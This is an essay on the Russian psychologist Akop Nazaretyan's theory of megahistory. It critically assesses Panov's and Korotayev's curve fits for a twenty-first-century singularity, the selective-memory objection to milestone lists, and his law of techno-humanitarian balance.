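# Akop Nazaretyan's English-language articles on megahistory and the twenty-first-century singularity

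## Who Nazaretyan was and what he meant by megahistory

Akop Nazaretyan (1948–2019) was a Moscow psychologist who argued for nearly three decades that the universe, life and humanity share one history with one direction. He was a senior research professor at the Institute of Oriental Studies of the Russian Academy of Sciences, where he directed a centre for megahistory and forecasting, and a full professor at Moscow State University. *Nazaretyan, Akop P*, his author page on the Sociostudies website, which hosts several of his English articles, credits him with more than 300 scholarly publications. Most of the books it lists are in Russian, and some are unrelated to cosmology, such as a collection of his lectures on aggressive crowds, mass panic and rumours. His writing about the cosmos also drew on psychology, because he thought that moods, fears and beliefs determine whether societies survive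 and wanted a history of the universe that included them.

Big history is the study of the past as one story from the Big Bang to the present. The historian David Christian gave the field its English name in 1991. Scholars founded the International Big History Association in 2010, and its Journal of Big History first appeared in 2017. Big historians take the age of the universe from cosmologists, the origin of species from biologists and the first cities from archaeologists, and look for patterns across the whole story. Nazaretyan used "Universal History" and "Mega-History" as equivalents, but his own version, megahistory, adds the thesis that mind and information are causes in that story and that their influence has grown with time.

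### World, global and universal history

In *Mega-History and the Twenty-First Century Singularity Puzzle* (2017), Nazaretyan presents megahistory as the widest of three frameworks, each containing the one before. The first, world history, emerged at the end of the eighteenth century. It follows humanity from the Palaeolithic to modern times and assumes a common human development. Early versions put Europe at the centre. Critics such as Nikolai Danilevsky and Oswald Spengler argued that civilisations rise and fall separately and that no event has ever mattered to all of humankind. Nazaretyan thought that archaeology had settled the dispute. He counted at least seven turning points for the whole species, including the invention of farming and the "Axial" upheaval in religion and ethics of the first millennium BC.

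Global history, in Nazaretyan's sense, dates from the first half of the twentieth century. Historians now mostly use the phrase for the study of links between regions. The Russian geochemist Vladimir Vernadsky and the French anthropologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin described an Earth on which first life and then culture became the leading agent, so that human history became a phase in the planet's history. They did not extend this history to the universe because they shared the common belief that the universe was infinite and unchanging, and Nazaretyan wrote in *Western and Russian Traditions of Big History* (2005) that "eternity cannot have a history".

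That obstacle disappeared when cosmologists found that the universe is expanding and therefore has a past. Just as important to Nazaretyan was the discovery by physicists and chemists that some systems can move away from equilibrium by themselves, and stay away from it by drawing on their surroundings. This theory of self-organisation offered a reason why the universe's history might run towards complexity without anyone having planned it.

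### Six trends and one formula

Nazaretyan's case for a direction in human history rests, in 2017, on six long-run trends:

- growth of world population
- growth of technological power
- growing complexity of social organisation
- growing information capacity of the mind
- improvement of the cultural mechanisms that regulate behaviour
- growing weight of "virtual realities"

The last item is broader than computer simulation, because he used "virtual" for ideas, values, doctrines, works of art and scientific findings, which change the physical world only through what people do. It was a late addition, absent from the five trends listed in the 2005 article.

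Nazaretyan wrote that anyone can put figures to the first three trends, while the last three need special methods and arguments. His theory depends most on the last three, for which the evidence is weaker. Few historians would dispute that population and technical power have grown. It is much harder to show that cultures have become better at restraining their members, and his forecast for this century depends on that claim.

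Even the firm trends are visible only at a large scale. Nazaretyan compared the historian's choice of scale to a choice of lens. A wide-angle lens shows tribes and civilisations flourishing and decaying with no common pattern, and only a telephoto lens shows humanity as a whole, with the lead passing from one region to another. He placed the first cave pictures and the first boats, for example, in Australia. His point about method is reasonable but also convenient, since at the scale he chose, the collapse of any particular society cannot count against the trend. He also treats humanity as one evolving system throughout, including the many thousands of years when people in Australia and the Americas had no contact with the rest. He asserts that many observations prove this unity, but he does not list them.

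He summed up the trends as "moving away from the natural state", a formula he called "grotesque". Natural here means probable in the physical sense. Gas spreads evenly through a room because its molecules can be arranged in vastly more ways when spread out than when packed into one corner. Entropy measures the number of possible arrangements, and under the second law of thermodynamics an isolated system drifts towards the more probable ones. Yet over nearly 14 billion years the universe has produced stars, then cells, then cities, each less probable than what came before. The astrophysicist Eric Chaisson speaks of two arrows of time, a thermodynamic one and a cosmological one. The two are compatible because order can grow in one place by increasing disorder elsewhere, and because very little matter takes part. Most matter never formed atoms, only a tiny portion of atoms joined into organic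 molecules, and very few living lineages built anything like a society.

Applying the formula to society, Nazaretyan held that people have overcome each great crisis in their relations with nature by becoming more artificial. Hunters took up farming, farming societies industrialised, and industrial societies moved to an information economy. He therefore dismissed calls to go back to nature.

The word means "probable" in the physics but "wild" in the history, and the two need not coincide. A wheat field is more artificial than the forest it replaced, but it holds far fewer species and is not obviously less probable. Nazaretyan's partial answer was a law he formulated from the work of his colleague E. A. Sedov. According to *Akop Nazaretyan's contributions to the big history research* (Panov, 2023), the law holds that diversity at the top of a hierarchy grows when diversity at the lower levels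 shrinks. On this view, the field's lower diversity supports the city's greater diversity. This saves the formula only if someone can measure the complexity of field and city together, which is much harder than counting people or horsepower.

### Survival far from equilibrium

Nazaretyan's explanation of why complexity grows starts with what organisms need to stay alive. An organism in equilibrium with its surroundings is dead, so a living one has to work against the drift towards equilibrium. This takes energy from outside, and the organism keeps its own order by increasing the disorder around it. It also needs information to find food, avoid being eaten and anticipate what comes next. The Soviet biophysicist Ervin Bauer called this condition "sustainable non-equilibrium" in the 1930s, and Nazaretyan extended the idea to societies.

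A successful system expands while resources last, and sooner or later it exhausts or poisons its surroundings. Nazaretyan called such a crisis "endo-exogenous", a term from ecology, because the threat comes from the environment but the system's own activity caused it. If the system cannot move elsewhere, it either degrades or finds a more complex way of living. He used "phase transition", the physics term for changes such as the freezing of water, for a shift to greater complexity by the whole biosphere or all of humanity.

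Alexander Panov, a Moscow physicist who built on Nazaretyan's lists of crises, gives two examples of what he calls Nazaretyan's rule of redundant diversity. Early single-celled organisms gave off oxygen, which was poisonous to them. As it built up, they lost their dominance to more complex cells that needed oxygen and had been living in marginal niches. Much later, Stone Age hunters wiped out the large animals they lived on, and farming, until then a minor practice with mainly ritual uses, became the new basis of life. In both cases, the solution already existed among forms that had been of little use, and it became dominant because of the crisis. The rule's main attraction is that it explains such changes without assuming foresight or purpose.

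The examples fit the rule imperfectly. Panov dates the oxygen crisis to 1.5 billion years ago and calls it the Neoproterozoic revolution, but geologists date the first large rise in oxygen to about 2.4 billion years ago and the start of the Neoproterozoic era to one billion years ago. Researchers still disagree about how much hunting and climate change each contributed to the extinction of the large Ice Age animals. In a 2019 article in the Journal of Big History, David LePoire, an American environmental scientist, describes a more gradual start to farming, in which population rose slowly, competition for land rose with it, and a few hunters began to settle. LePoire agrees that human societies mostly generate their own transitions, but for natural ecosystems he gives more weight to outside causes, such as drifting continents and a warming sun.

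In Nazaretyan's theory, solving one crisis eventually leads to another, because the solution moves a society further from equilibrium, where it does more work and puts more strain on its surroundings. He called this "delayed dysfunction". Farming, for example, rescued the hunters but, by Panov's account, led in the end to the agrarian crisis of the late Middle Ages. Nazaretyan concluded that crises should come at shorter and shorter intervals, which is why he was interested in a singularity.

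Nazaretyan denied that any of this amounts to a plan or to a movement from worse to better. In his view, people look back on a run of successes and call it progress, although there were many more failures. But he did include one thing that resembles a purpose, a drive in living matter to keep itself far from equilibrium. In 2005 he compared it to the *élan vital*, the vital impulse that the philosopher Henri Bergson saw at work in evolution. He may not have needed this drive, since natural selection already explains why surviving organisms behave as if bent on survival. Panov admired the theory and called it a reliable foundation, but he also described it as an approximate, qualitative picture that still requires detail and criticism.

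### The Western and the Russian tradition

Nazaretyan presented these ideas as a Russian inheritance. He argued in 2005 that most Western big historians thought in terms of equilibrium and described evolution as a matter of mass and energy, which reduced thought and culture to by-products that cause nothing. He traced the Russian line from the physician and philosopher Alexander Bogdanov in the 1910s through Bauer to Ilya Prigogine, a Russian-born Belgian chemist. In his account, it reached big history in 1980 with Erich Jantsch's *The Self-Organizing Universe*, which he regarded as the first real work in the field. He was surprised to find that none of his Western colleagues had heard of Jantsch. He also noticed that rich Western universities brought in up to twenty professors to teach a big history course, none of them a psychologist.

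Nazaretyan's argument for mind as a cause begins with a remark by the mathematician Norbert Wiener that information is neither matter nor energy. Organisms compete for energy, and those with a better model of their surroundings get more of it, so information matters more over time. As evidence he cited Vernadsky's index of brain development in vertebrates, which is 1 for today's animals, 0.5 for those of 25 million years ago and 0.25 for those of 67 million years ago. He accepted Chaisson's finding that more complex structures have denser flows of energy passing through them, and added that complex systems can handle denser flows because they have become cleverer.

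The dispute matters most for predictions about the distant future. Christian expected the stars to go out and the universe to grow too cold for life, and suspected that modern society is already close to the limit of complexity the universe can produce. Nazaretyan saw no fixed limit to what mind might control. He sided with the Russian "Cosmists", thinkers who expected intelligence to spread into space.

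The contrast is only partly fair to his Western colleagues. The charge about equilibrium hardly applies to Chaisson, since a system with a constant flow of energy through it is by definition out of equilibrium. Nazaretyan conceded that Christian's *Maps of Time* (2004) paid more attention to far-from-equilibrium states than Christian's earlier papers had. In that book Christian also explains human history by "collective learning", the ability of people to share and store knowledge through language, which is clearly an informational cause. The description best fits the Dutch big historian Fred Spier, who explains complexity by flows of energy through matter under suitable conditions. But by Nazaretyan's own account, the course at Amsterdam, where Spier taught, included a lecture on the psychological side of big history, given by a teacher from Moscow.

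The national labels are not very accurate either. Prigogine worked in Belgium, and Jantsch was an Austrian who emigrated to the United States. The physicist David Deutsch, who works in Oxford, reached much the same view of intelligence, apparently without knowing of the Cosmists. In *The Polyfurcation Century* (2018), Nazaretyan himself reported that arguments for a cosmic role of mind had become widespread among astrophysicists outside Russia since the late 1990s.

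A disagreement about limits remains, and his evidence on it is thin. He argued that most twentieth-century technical achievements had looked impossible under nineteenth-century physics. Yet he granted that no law of classical physics had been dramatically overturned. Engineers had disproved people's guesses about what the laws allow, but the laws still held, including the second law of thermodynamics, on which Christian's prediction of a cold future depends. Wiener's remark does not exempt information from physics either, since every brain and computer uses energy to process it.

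### The English texts and their reception

Nazaretyan's English articles overlap so much that a few of them cover his whole theory. His 2005 comparison of Western and Russian traditions, in the *Journal for General Philosophy of Science*, is the best source for his view of the field. *Mega-Evolution and Big History*, his chapter in the collection *Evolution: A Big History Perspective*, is largely the same text, with the same three-part plan and many of the same paragraphs, lightly edited. The chapter discusses his colleagues Christian, Spier and Chaisson, who also have chapters in the collection, according to Sociostudies' *List of Articles*. "Technology, Psychology and Catastrophes", a 2009 article in *Social Evolution & History*, deals with the decline of violence.

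The 2017 article, in the same journal, consists of adapted fragments from a 2015 monograph. It connects the six trends to the acceleration of history and to Nazaretyan's law of techno-humanitarian balance, the claim that stronger technology requires stronger restraint. "The Polyfurcation Century" repeats the account of acceleration and the law, in places almost word for word, and adds a long argument about whether people can find meaning in life without an enemy. In December 2016 the Global Challenges Foundation in Stockholm invited Nazaretyan to write a paper on the challenges humanity faces this century, and the article is the journal version of that paper. It appeared in the spring 2018 issue of the *Journal of Big History* and is his only known research article there. The first issue of 2017, Volume II Number 2 (Gustafson 2018), and the second issue of 2019 list nothing by him.

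Two more chapters came out after his death. "Big History and the Singularity" is chapter 19 of *The Routledge Companion to Big History* (Benjamin, Quaedackers and Baker 2020) and reuses the 2017 article's opening on three rival patterns of history. The other is in a 2020 volume on the singularity edited by Andrey Korotayev and David LePoire. An earlier chapter, *Non-linear Futures*, appeared in 2016 in a Brill collection on globalisation. Because these pieces share so much text, their agreement adds no evidence for their claims.

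Big historians knew him well and liked him. Sociostudies' *Akop Nazaretyan passed away* (2019) collects messages from colleagues in several countries. Lowell Gustafson, who edited the *Journal of Big History*, called him a "friend and scholar and visionary", and Craig Benjamin, who co-edited the Routledge volume, praised his thinking about megahistory and human psychology. Condolences are weak evidence that anyone accepted a theory, and several of these people had also published him. Christian's message is the most informative because it discusses his ideas. Christian credited Nazaretyan with reminding him of Russia's tradition of universal history and thought the world now needs the idea of a techno-humanitarian balance. He also recalled "intense disagreements but never any animosity", and wrote that he had always pressed his friend on the evolutionary mechanisms behind the balance.

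## The claim that history reaches a singularity this century

Nazaretyan's theory led him to expect crises to come faster over time, and he believed that Panov, the Australian economist Graeme Snooks and the American inventor Ray Kurzweil had measured this acceleration. He stressed in 2017 that they had worked independently, from different sources and with different mathematics. He wrote that all three found that the intervals between phase transitions had shrunk in a regular progression for four billion years. If the curve continues, it becomes vertical around the middle of this century, when the intervals shrink to zero. Evolution on Earth therefore cannot go on as before, and he expected a transition "comparable to the emergence of life" within decades.

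Nazaretyan also concluded from this regularity that the causes of the great crises lay within the biosphere and, later, within society. Meteorite impacts, volcanic eruptions and climate shifts follow no common timetable, so if they had caused the crises, the crises should have come at irregular times.

### Panov's rule

Panov's calculation is the most explicit of the three. Panov (2005), in *Scaling law of the biological evolution*, listed nineteen events, from the origin of life (number 0) to the information revolution of about 1950 (number 18), and fitted them to one formula:

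t* − tₙ = T / αⁿ

Here tₙ is the date of transition number n, t* is the date of the singularity, and T is the whole span, about 4 billion years. The remaining time shrinks by a factor of α with each transition. Panov's best fit was α = 2.67 ± 0.15 and t* = 2004 ± 15 years. Snooks had proposed a similar factor, 3, in 1996. With Panov's values, about 217,000 years remain after ten transitions and about 84 years after eighteen.

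| n | Transition | Years before 2004, Panov's list | Years before 2004, formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Oxygen crisis | 1.5 billion | 1.5 billion |
| 4 | Mammals replace dinosaurs | 66 million | 79 million |
| 8 | Fire, *Homo erectus* | 700,000 | 1.5 million |
| 10 | Neanderthal culture | 100,000–150,000 | 217,000 |
| 12 | Farming | 9,000–12,000 | 30,000 |
| 16 | Printing, early manufacture | about 500 | 600 |
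| 18 | Information revolution | 54 | 84 |

The formula's figure for farming is off by a factor of nearly three. Panov also let T vary when he fitted his line, which brings it closer to the dates than these round figures do. Errors of this size look small on a graph that spans eight orders of magnitude, and he wrote that moving each date by up to 30 per cent would not harm the analysis.

The rate of change follows from the formula in two steps. Taking logarithms gives the number of transitions up to any date t:

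n = [ln T − ln(t* − t)] / ln α

Differentiating with respect to time gives the number of transitions per year:

dn/dt = 1 / [ln α × (t* − t)]

Since ln 2.67 is about 0.98, the rate is close to one divided by the years remaining. Transitions occur roughly once every thousand years when the singularity is a thousand years away, and roughly once a century when it is a century away.

Writers on the subject call this pattern geometric, logarithmic or hyperbolic, and all three words are correct because they describe different quantities. The intervals form a geometric series, in which each is the previous one divided by 2.67. The count of transitions is logarithmic, because it rises by one whenever the remaining time shrinks by that factor. The rate is hyperbolic, because it equals a constant divided by the remaining time, and so becomes infinite when no time remains. The acceleration is not exponential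 over time, although Kurzweil called it exponential. A quantity that grows exponentially, such as one that doubles every century, is finite at every date and so has no singularity.

Panov tested the rule outside his list by extending it further back in time. It implied that the chemical evolution leading to life had taken 5 to 7 billion years, which is longer than the Earth has existed. On Earth this stage seems to have lasted less than 200 million years. Panov suggested that the chemical evolution had happened on older planets and that meteorites had carried the results here, and Nazaretyan adopted the idea that life had a cosmic origin. They may be right, but the first time anyone applied the rule beyond its own data, it fit only with an extra hypothesis. Panov warned that the rule "can not be used for any serious prediction" of the far future.

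The looseness of the fit also weakens Nazaretyan's argument about causes. Panov's list includes the end of the dinosaurs, which most geologists attribute to an asteroid. Given the errors elsewhere in the table, the asteroid could have struck 40 million or 130 million years ago and the event would still fall acceptably close to the line, so the fit cannot rule out accidental causes. A weaker version of the claim could still be true, in which outside shocks sometimes set off a crisis while the system's own growth determines the average pace, but the curve alone cannot establish that either.

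### Korotayev's re-analysis

Korotayev, a colleague at Nazaretyan's institute, made the most thorough examination of these numbers in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications* (2018), published in the same journal and year as "The Polyfurcation Century". He compared Panov's list with 27 milestones compiled by Theodore Modis, a forecaster based in Switzerland. Kurzweil had used Modis's list in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). For each milestone, Korotayev calculated a rate by dividing one by the number of years to the next milestone. He then searched for the singularity date that gave the best-fitting curve.

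For the Modis–Kurzweil list, the best-fitting singularity date was 2029, and the rate in year t was 2.054/(2029 − t)^1.003. For Panov's list, the date was 2027, the numerator 1.886 and the exponent 1.01. An exponent of exactly 1 would give a pure hyperbola. The numerators are nearer 2 than 1 largely because Korotayev assigned each rate to the start of its interval. R², the share of the variation that a curve explains, was 0.9989 and 0.9991 respectively. A later version of the article, Korotayev (2025) in *The 21st Century Singularity in the Big History Perspective*, gives an R² of only 0.28 for an exponential curve fitted to the Modis–Kurzweil list.

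These fits are less impressive than they look. The gap after a milestone can never be longer than the time remaining before the singularity, so the two quantities shrink together on any list whose milestones get closer together towards the end. If each milestone leaves between a fifth and four-fifths of the time that remained at the previous one, the rates differ from a hyperbola by at most a factor of four, while rising more than fifty-million-fold along the list. On the logarithmic scale that Korotayev used, almost any such list would score close to 1. The result does rule out exponential growth and milestones evenly spaced in time, but it is little evidence as to whether a precise law is at work.

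Korotayev also corrected Nazaretyan by name, noting that Snooks had not calculated a singularity, that Kurzweil had not formally extrapolated the curve because he took it for an exponential, and that Panov had calculated a date, but it was 2004. Nazaretyan had called the mid-century result "unanimous" in 2017 and "nearly unanimous" in 2018, but none of the three had obtained it from the curve. Kurzweil did forecast a singularity for 2045, but by other reasoning.

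The corrections are sound, and the three were also less independent than Nazaretyan suggested. Panov chose his transitions partly by criteria that Nazaretyan had proposed, and he cited Snooks's earlier work. The date also depends on the method, since Panov's list gives 2004 by his own procedure and 2027 by Korotayev's. Nazaretyan had one further argument for mid-century, the build-up of harmful mutations as medicine keeps more children alive. He reached that date by linear extrapolation, which he blamed for most failed forecasts in his 2018 article.

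### The lesson of world population

Korotayev accepted the hyperbola but expected it to end in a slowdown, and his main reason was the history of world population. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues showed in *Science* that population since the year 1 had followed a hyperbola, which Korotayev rounds to

N = 215,000 / (2027 − t)

with N in millions. Their own fit put the singularity at 2026.87, and they titled the article "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026". They did not expect an infinite population. Their point was that a pattern many centuries old was about to end.

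Von Foerster's formula gives 3.2 billion people for 1960, close to the true figure of about 3 billion. For 2020 it gives almost 31 billion, but the true figure was under 8 billion. The population stopped following this curve in the early 1970s as birth rates fell, and the predicted doomsday has now passed with a little over 8 billion people alive.

Korotayev argued that the link between this curve and the milestones is causal. More people produce more inventions, and inventions allow more people to live, so each speeds up the other. He cited calculations by Alexey Fomin in which population grew by a factor of 2.5 to 2.8 between one transition and the next, close to Panov's α. If population multiplies by α at every transition, the rate of transitions is proportional to population as long as population grows hyperbolically. If population departs from its curve, the milestones should therefore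 depart from theirs too. Korotayev dated the turn to about 1973 and cited research on slowing technical and economic growth. He quotes LePoire, who attributed the slowdown to costlier energy, fewer fundamental discoveries in the physical sciences and the expense of looking after the environment.

This criticism applies only partly to Nazaretyan. Korotayev counts him among those who take the equation literally, as a forecast of change speeding up by orders of magnitude. But Nazaretyan wrote in 2017 that evolution "cannot continue the algorithm it has followed", so both men thought the old pattern must end. Nazaretyan even considered long-term stabilisation as one possible outcome, though he thought it would eventually end in collapse.

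The criticism is much stronger when applied to the scale of the change he expected. He inferred an event as momentous as the origin of life from the failure of a curve. Von Foerster's curve also failed, and smaller families followed. A formula's failure at a certain date doesn't show what will replace it, so Nazaretyan needed some other argument that the change would be drastic. He had little time to supply one in reply, since he died a few months after Korotayev's article appeared. Korotayev and LePoire, in *The Singularity in Big History*, report that contributors to the 2020 volume containing his last chapter disagreed about the pattern, with some expecting a technological singularity, some expecting a levelling off, and some seeing no pattern.

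### Milestones and memory

Doubt about whether there is any pattern begins with how people choose milestones. In *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, Schmidhuber (2006) built a list in which each interval is half the one before. It starts with modern humans leaving Africa, 512 lifetimes of 80 years before 2040, and converges on that year. He told readers to distrust the list because he was born in 1963 and wanted to see the predicted event, so he might have picked milestones that suited him.

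Schmidhuber imagined a historian in 1525 finding the same pattern of halving intervals. Printing had reached Europe around 1444, Columbus reached America 48 years later, and the Reformation began about 24 years after that. If the intervals kept halving, history would end in 1540. He suggested that people and history books give equal space to longer and longer stretches of the past, so that the period from two to four lifetimes ago gets about as much attention as the one from four to eight.

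Such a habit alone would produce the curve. If every doubling of distance into the past receives the same number of entries, the density of entries at any date is inversely proportional to the number of years between that date and the present. This gives the same hyperbola, with the singularity at the moment of writing. Panov first presented his results in November 2003 and found a singularity in 2004. The American historian Henry Adams, whom Korotayev mentions as a forerunner, calculated in 1909 that the date would be 1921, though another version of his calculation gave 2025.

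Korotayev had shared the doubt. He had "lots of complaints" about how Panov and Modis had chosen, described and dated their milestones, and took their lists seriously only when both gave nearly the same equation. Panov and Modis had not known of each other's work, and they cited no source in common. Modis used Western works in English. Of Panov's thirty references, eighteen were Russian works and nine were translations into Russian. Their milestones also differ, and only the origin of life has more or less the same name and date in both lists.

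Separate sources rule out copying, but not a habit of memory that Russian and Western scholars share. The differences between the lists count against Korotayev, because two careful observers recording real turning points should have found mostly the same ones. The lists instead share their spacing, as Schmidhuber's explanation predicts. Korotayev could answer that the two men drew different samples from one process that really was accelerating. That is possible, and the population figures support it for the human period, because they do not depend on anyone's choice of milestones. No comparable count supports the curve across the preceding billions of years.

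Modis (2025) addresses the objection in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, where he repeats his earlier remark that forgetting alone "would suffice to explain the exponential pattern". He answers that people do not forget the most important milestones, and that his forecast depends mainly on the six most recent, from the Renaissance onwards. This protects his forecast but gives up most of the evidence, since a curve that rests on six events in about five centuries does not describe a law of cosmic history.

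Modis's record also shows how much depends on judging what counts as a milestone. In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, an update of his 2002 forecast, he noted that continued acceleration would have brought milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, and that none had come. Someone else might have counted the smartphone or gene editing. His bell-shaped curve put the next milestone around 2033. He now counts the arrival of AI in 2023 as that milestone, ten years early, and expects the next in about 2050.

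A better test would have people who do not know the hypothesis choose the events, using a definition fixed in advance. None of the lists here was compiled this way.

### Slowdown or break

The hyperbola already fits recent history poorly. Korotayev's constants for Panov's list, which ends with the collapse of the Communist bloc in 1991, put the next transitions in about 2010, 2019, 2023 and 2025, with more following at ever shorter intervals during 2026. Each should be as significant as the Industrial Revolution, and hardly anyone would claim that many events of that scale. The remaining question is how history is departing from the curve.

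In a slowdown, the gaps between major transitions lengthen and the growth of population, output and productivity declines gradually, while people remain the source of invention. In a break, invention might come to depend on something other than the number of people, and output might then grow far faster than ever before, or a catastrophe might destroy the capacity to invent. Kapeliushnikov (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and the problem of singularity in economics*, reports the argument that if a singularity were near, some key macroeconomic indicators would already be behaving unusually. This test works better for explosive growth than for catastrophe, which could happen without any earlier change in those indicators.

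Korotayev's evidence that technology was slowing dates from 2018 and earlier, before the AI results of the past two years. Scott Aaronson's "I've been drinking wine in my kitchen" (November 2026) reports that on 23 November 2026 Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a problem open since the late 1970s. Both proofs had versions for Lean, a program that checks proofs step by step. They establish that, over ordinary numbers, the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute the permanent, a certain function of a matrix, grows faster than any fixed power of the matrix's size. In "Formalizing the Enormous Theorem" (October 2026), the company Axiom Math announced a computer-checked version of the classification of finite simple groups, whose human proof is about 15,000 pages long. Dozens of AI agents, directed by the company's staff, produced the checked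 version in 24 days. OpenAI's "GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities" (November 2026) reports laboratory tests in which proteins based on designs by its general-purpose model GPT-6.2 showed evidence of binding across five targets. Specialised biology models helped to supply sequences and choose candidates.

These results count against any claim that discovery is slowing in every field. They also weaken the analogy with population, which depends on people being the source of inventions. If machines can make discoveries, falling birth rates need not slow invention. But Korotayev's claim concerned the long-term pace of technology and the economy as a whole. A proof in complexity theory does not raise output or make energy cheaper, and two remarkable years can occur within a long slowdown. The results do not support the hyperbola either, because it has no term for AI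 and its date does not depend on any computer built since 1991.

Korotayev has since moved closer to Nazaretyan. In *Мир стоит на пороге эпохи технологической сингулярности* ("The world is on the threshold of the technological singularity"), Akaev, Ilyin and Korotayev (2025) put the probability of human-level AI by 2027–2029 "close to one", because those years coincide with the dates of the evolutionary singularity. They expect a fundamental change in the mechanism of human evolution, over 15 to 20 years in which history could take different courses. But the version of Korotayev's re-analysis republished that year still ends with a slowdown. The 2025 argument from matching dates is also weaker than the one he made in 2018. He had then found 2027 in both Panov's list and von Foerster's population data, and warned that the match involved "a very high degree of coincidence".

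## The claim that restraint must keep pace with technology

Nazaretyan's law of techno-humanitarian balance is meant to explain why some societies survive their crises and others do not. It does not depend on the curve or on any date. Nazaretyan (2009) wrote in *Technology, Psychology and Catastrophes* that the greater the power of a society's tools and weapons, "the more advanced behavior-restraint is required" for the society to preserve itself. Restraint here covers logging and farming as well as fighting, because a society can also destroy itself by ruining its land. He conceded in the same article that the law's universality was still hypothetical.

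### From stone choppers to iron swords

The argument starts from the zoologist Konrad Lorenz's observation that species with dangerous natural weapons also have strong instincts against using them on their own kind. Humans descend from small apes with no claws and weak teeth, which had little need of such an instinct. About 2.5 million years ago, some of their descendants began making stone choppers and, Nazaretyan believed, breaking one another's skulls with them. They now had deadly weapons but no strong instinct against using them on one another. He supposed that killing within groups rose until most of the early toolmakers died out, which would explain why so few of the groups between ape and human became human.

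In his account, the survivors were neurotics, suggestible and prone to phobias, who came to fear that the dead would return to take revenge. This irrational fear made them more reluctant to kill their companions and more willing to look after the disabled. He thus traces the origin of morality to a mental disorder that compensated for a missing instinct.

The evidence for this story is thin. The oldest burials that most archaeologists accept are little more than 100,000 years old, so no physical evidence shows what toolmakers felt about the dead two million years earlier. A skull about 1.8 million years old from Dmanisi in Georgia belonged to someone who had lived for years without teeth. Others may have cared for this person, but they could have done so without fearing ghosts. Nazaretyan also cited the biologist Edward O. Wilson's calculation that lions kill one another more often, relative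 to their numbers, than people do, and took it as proof of how well culture restrains us. It could equally mean that lions have only a weak inhibition against killing each other, which would undermine the premise Nazaretyan took from Lorenz.

Nazaretyan saw the same sequence in later history, and his fullest example is the coming of iron. Bronze weapons were heavy, fragile and expensive, so small professional armies did the fighting. Iron weapons were cheap enough to arm every man. Kings kept the values of the Bronze Age, when rulers boasted to the gods of how many enemies they had killed, and battles became so bloody that they threatened the most advanced states. The response was the Axial upheaval in the middle of the first millennium BC. Conscience began to supplement the fear of gods, and commanders came to care more about achieving their aim than about how many they killed. When Cyrus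 of Persia took Babylon in 539 BC, he proclaimed that he had come to protect its people and gods from their own bad king.

There is good evidence that rulers changed what they boasted about, but their boasts don't reliably show how many people they killed, since a king has reasons to exaggerate both his cruelty and his mercy. The Axial thinkers also came at least five centuries after the first iron weapons, so other causes could have intervened. Nazaretyan was sometimes careless with his figures, too. He wrote that the Thirty Years War of 1618–1648 killed 80–90 per cent of the adult men of Central Europe, whereas historians mostly estimate that the German lands lost between 15 and 40 per cent of their total population.

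He gave one case in which the whole process took only a few years. During the Vietnam War, a "Paleolithic" tribe of Mountain Khmer acquired American carbines. The hunters mastered them, wiped out the game and shot one another, and the survivors left the mountains and disappeared. Nazaretyan took the story from "Society and Nature on the Threshold of the 21st Century", a 1994 article by S. A. Pegov and Yu. G. Puzachenko in a Russian social science journal. The title suggests a general essay rather than fieldwork, and his retelling does not name the tribe, the place or any witness. The highland peoples of Cambodia grew rice and used iron long before the war, so "Paleolithic" is almost certainly wrong, and the bombing gave them good reason to leave. The story illustrates what he meant by imbalance, but it is too poorly sourced to count as evidence for the law.

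### How success makes people reckless

The most original part of Nazaretyan's theory describes how people's attitudes change between the arrival of a new technology and the disaster that follows. New tools bring quick gains, and needs grow as fast as people satisfy them. People begin to feel that they can do anything and that resources will never run out. They look for new opponents who will resist, but not too much, and long for "small victorious wars", a phrase that Russians associate with their country's disastrous war against Japan in 1904. Nazaretyan calls this mood "catastrophophilia", a word he borrowed from the German philosopher Peter Sloterdijk.

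Nazaretyan explained the danger with two findings from psychology. Under the Yerkes–Dodson law, strong motivation helps people with simple tasks but hinders them with complex ones. Experiments by the Russian psychologist Viktor Petrenko showed that strong emotion reduces the number of dimensions along which people judge things, so the world looks simpler to them. Excited leaders therefore think more crudely just as their society becomes harder to run. Nazaretyan also drew on the American sociologist James Davies's theory that revolutions tend to follow a period of improvement, because expectations keep rising after conditions stop getting better.

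His favourite illustration was Europe before 1914. European armies lost only 106,000 soldiers in all the colonial wars of the nineteenth century, while millions of the people they fought died, and Europeans at home came to think of war as something distant that killed few of their own. He pointed to photographs of happy crowds in Petrograd, Berlin, Vienna and Paris in August 1914. Historians have since found that the enthusiasm was largely limited to the cities, and that many villagers and workers received the news with dread.

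Nazaretyan held that these symptoms let an observer diagnose a coming crisis while the economy still looks healthy. But he chose episodes that he knew had ended badly. To show that euphoria predicts disaster, he would also have had to count the euphoric periods that did not end in disaster.

### The unfinished formulas

Nazaretyan condensed the law into two expressions:

Si = f₁(R) / f₂(T)

Se = g(T…)

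Si is internal sustainability, a society's capacity to avoid disasters of its own making. Se is external sustainability, its capacity to withstand shocks from nature or from other societies. R is the quality of cultural regulation. T is technological potential, which must be greater than zero because a group without tools is a herd, not a society. f₁, f₂ and g are functions, and the dots stand for other influences that he did not name. Better regulation raises Si, while more powerful technology lowers Si and raises Se. As evidence for the second expression, he cited tables of natural disasters in which advanced countries lose more property but fewer lives. A technically powerful society is thus safer from droughts and nomads but more exposed to public moods and its leaders' mistakes, which he described as being less "fool-proof".

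If restraint (R) is very high relative to technology (T), a society becomes stable to the point of stagnation. Nazaretyan's classic example is Confucian China. If technology grows and restraint does not, crises become more likely. The psychology of success makes this worse by lowering restraint just when it should be rising.

In 2009 Nazaretyan wrote that the functions f₁ and f₂ and the methods of measurement were still "under consideration", and in 2017 he printed the same expressions with the functions still undefined. Without definitions of the functions, the formula cannot be used to work out how much restraint a new weapon calls for. He estimated that weapons became a million times more powerful in the hundred years up to the middle of the twentieth century. If f₁(R) were R and f₂(T) were T, restraint would have had to grow just as much to keep Si level. If f₂ rose only with the logarithm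 of T, a modest improvement might have been enough. He also proposed to estimate Si as the number of catastrophes relative to population, which would make the most disaster-prone society the most sustainable, so he must have meant the inverse.

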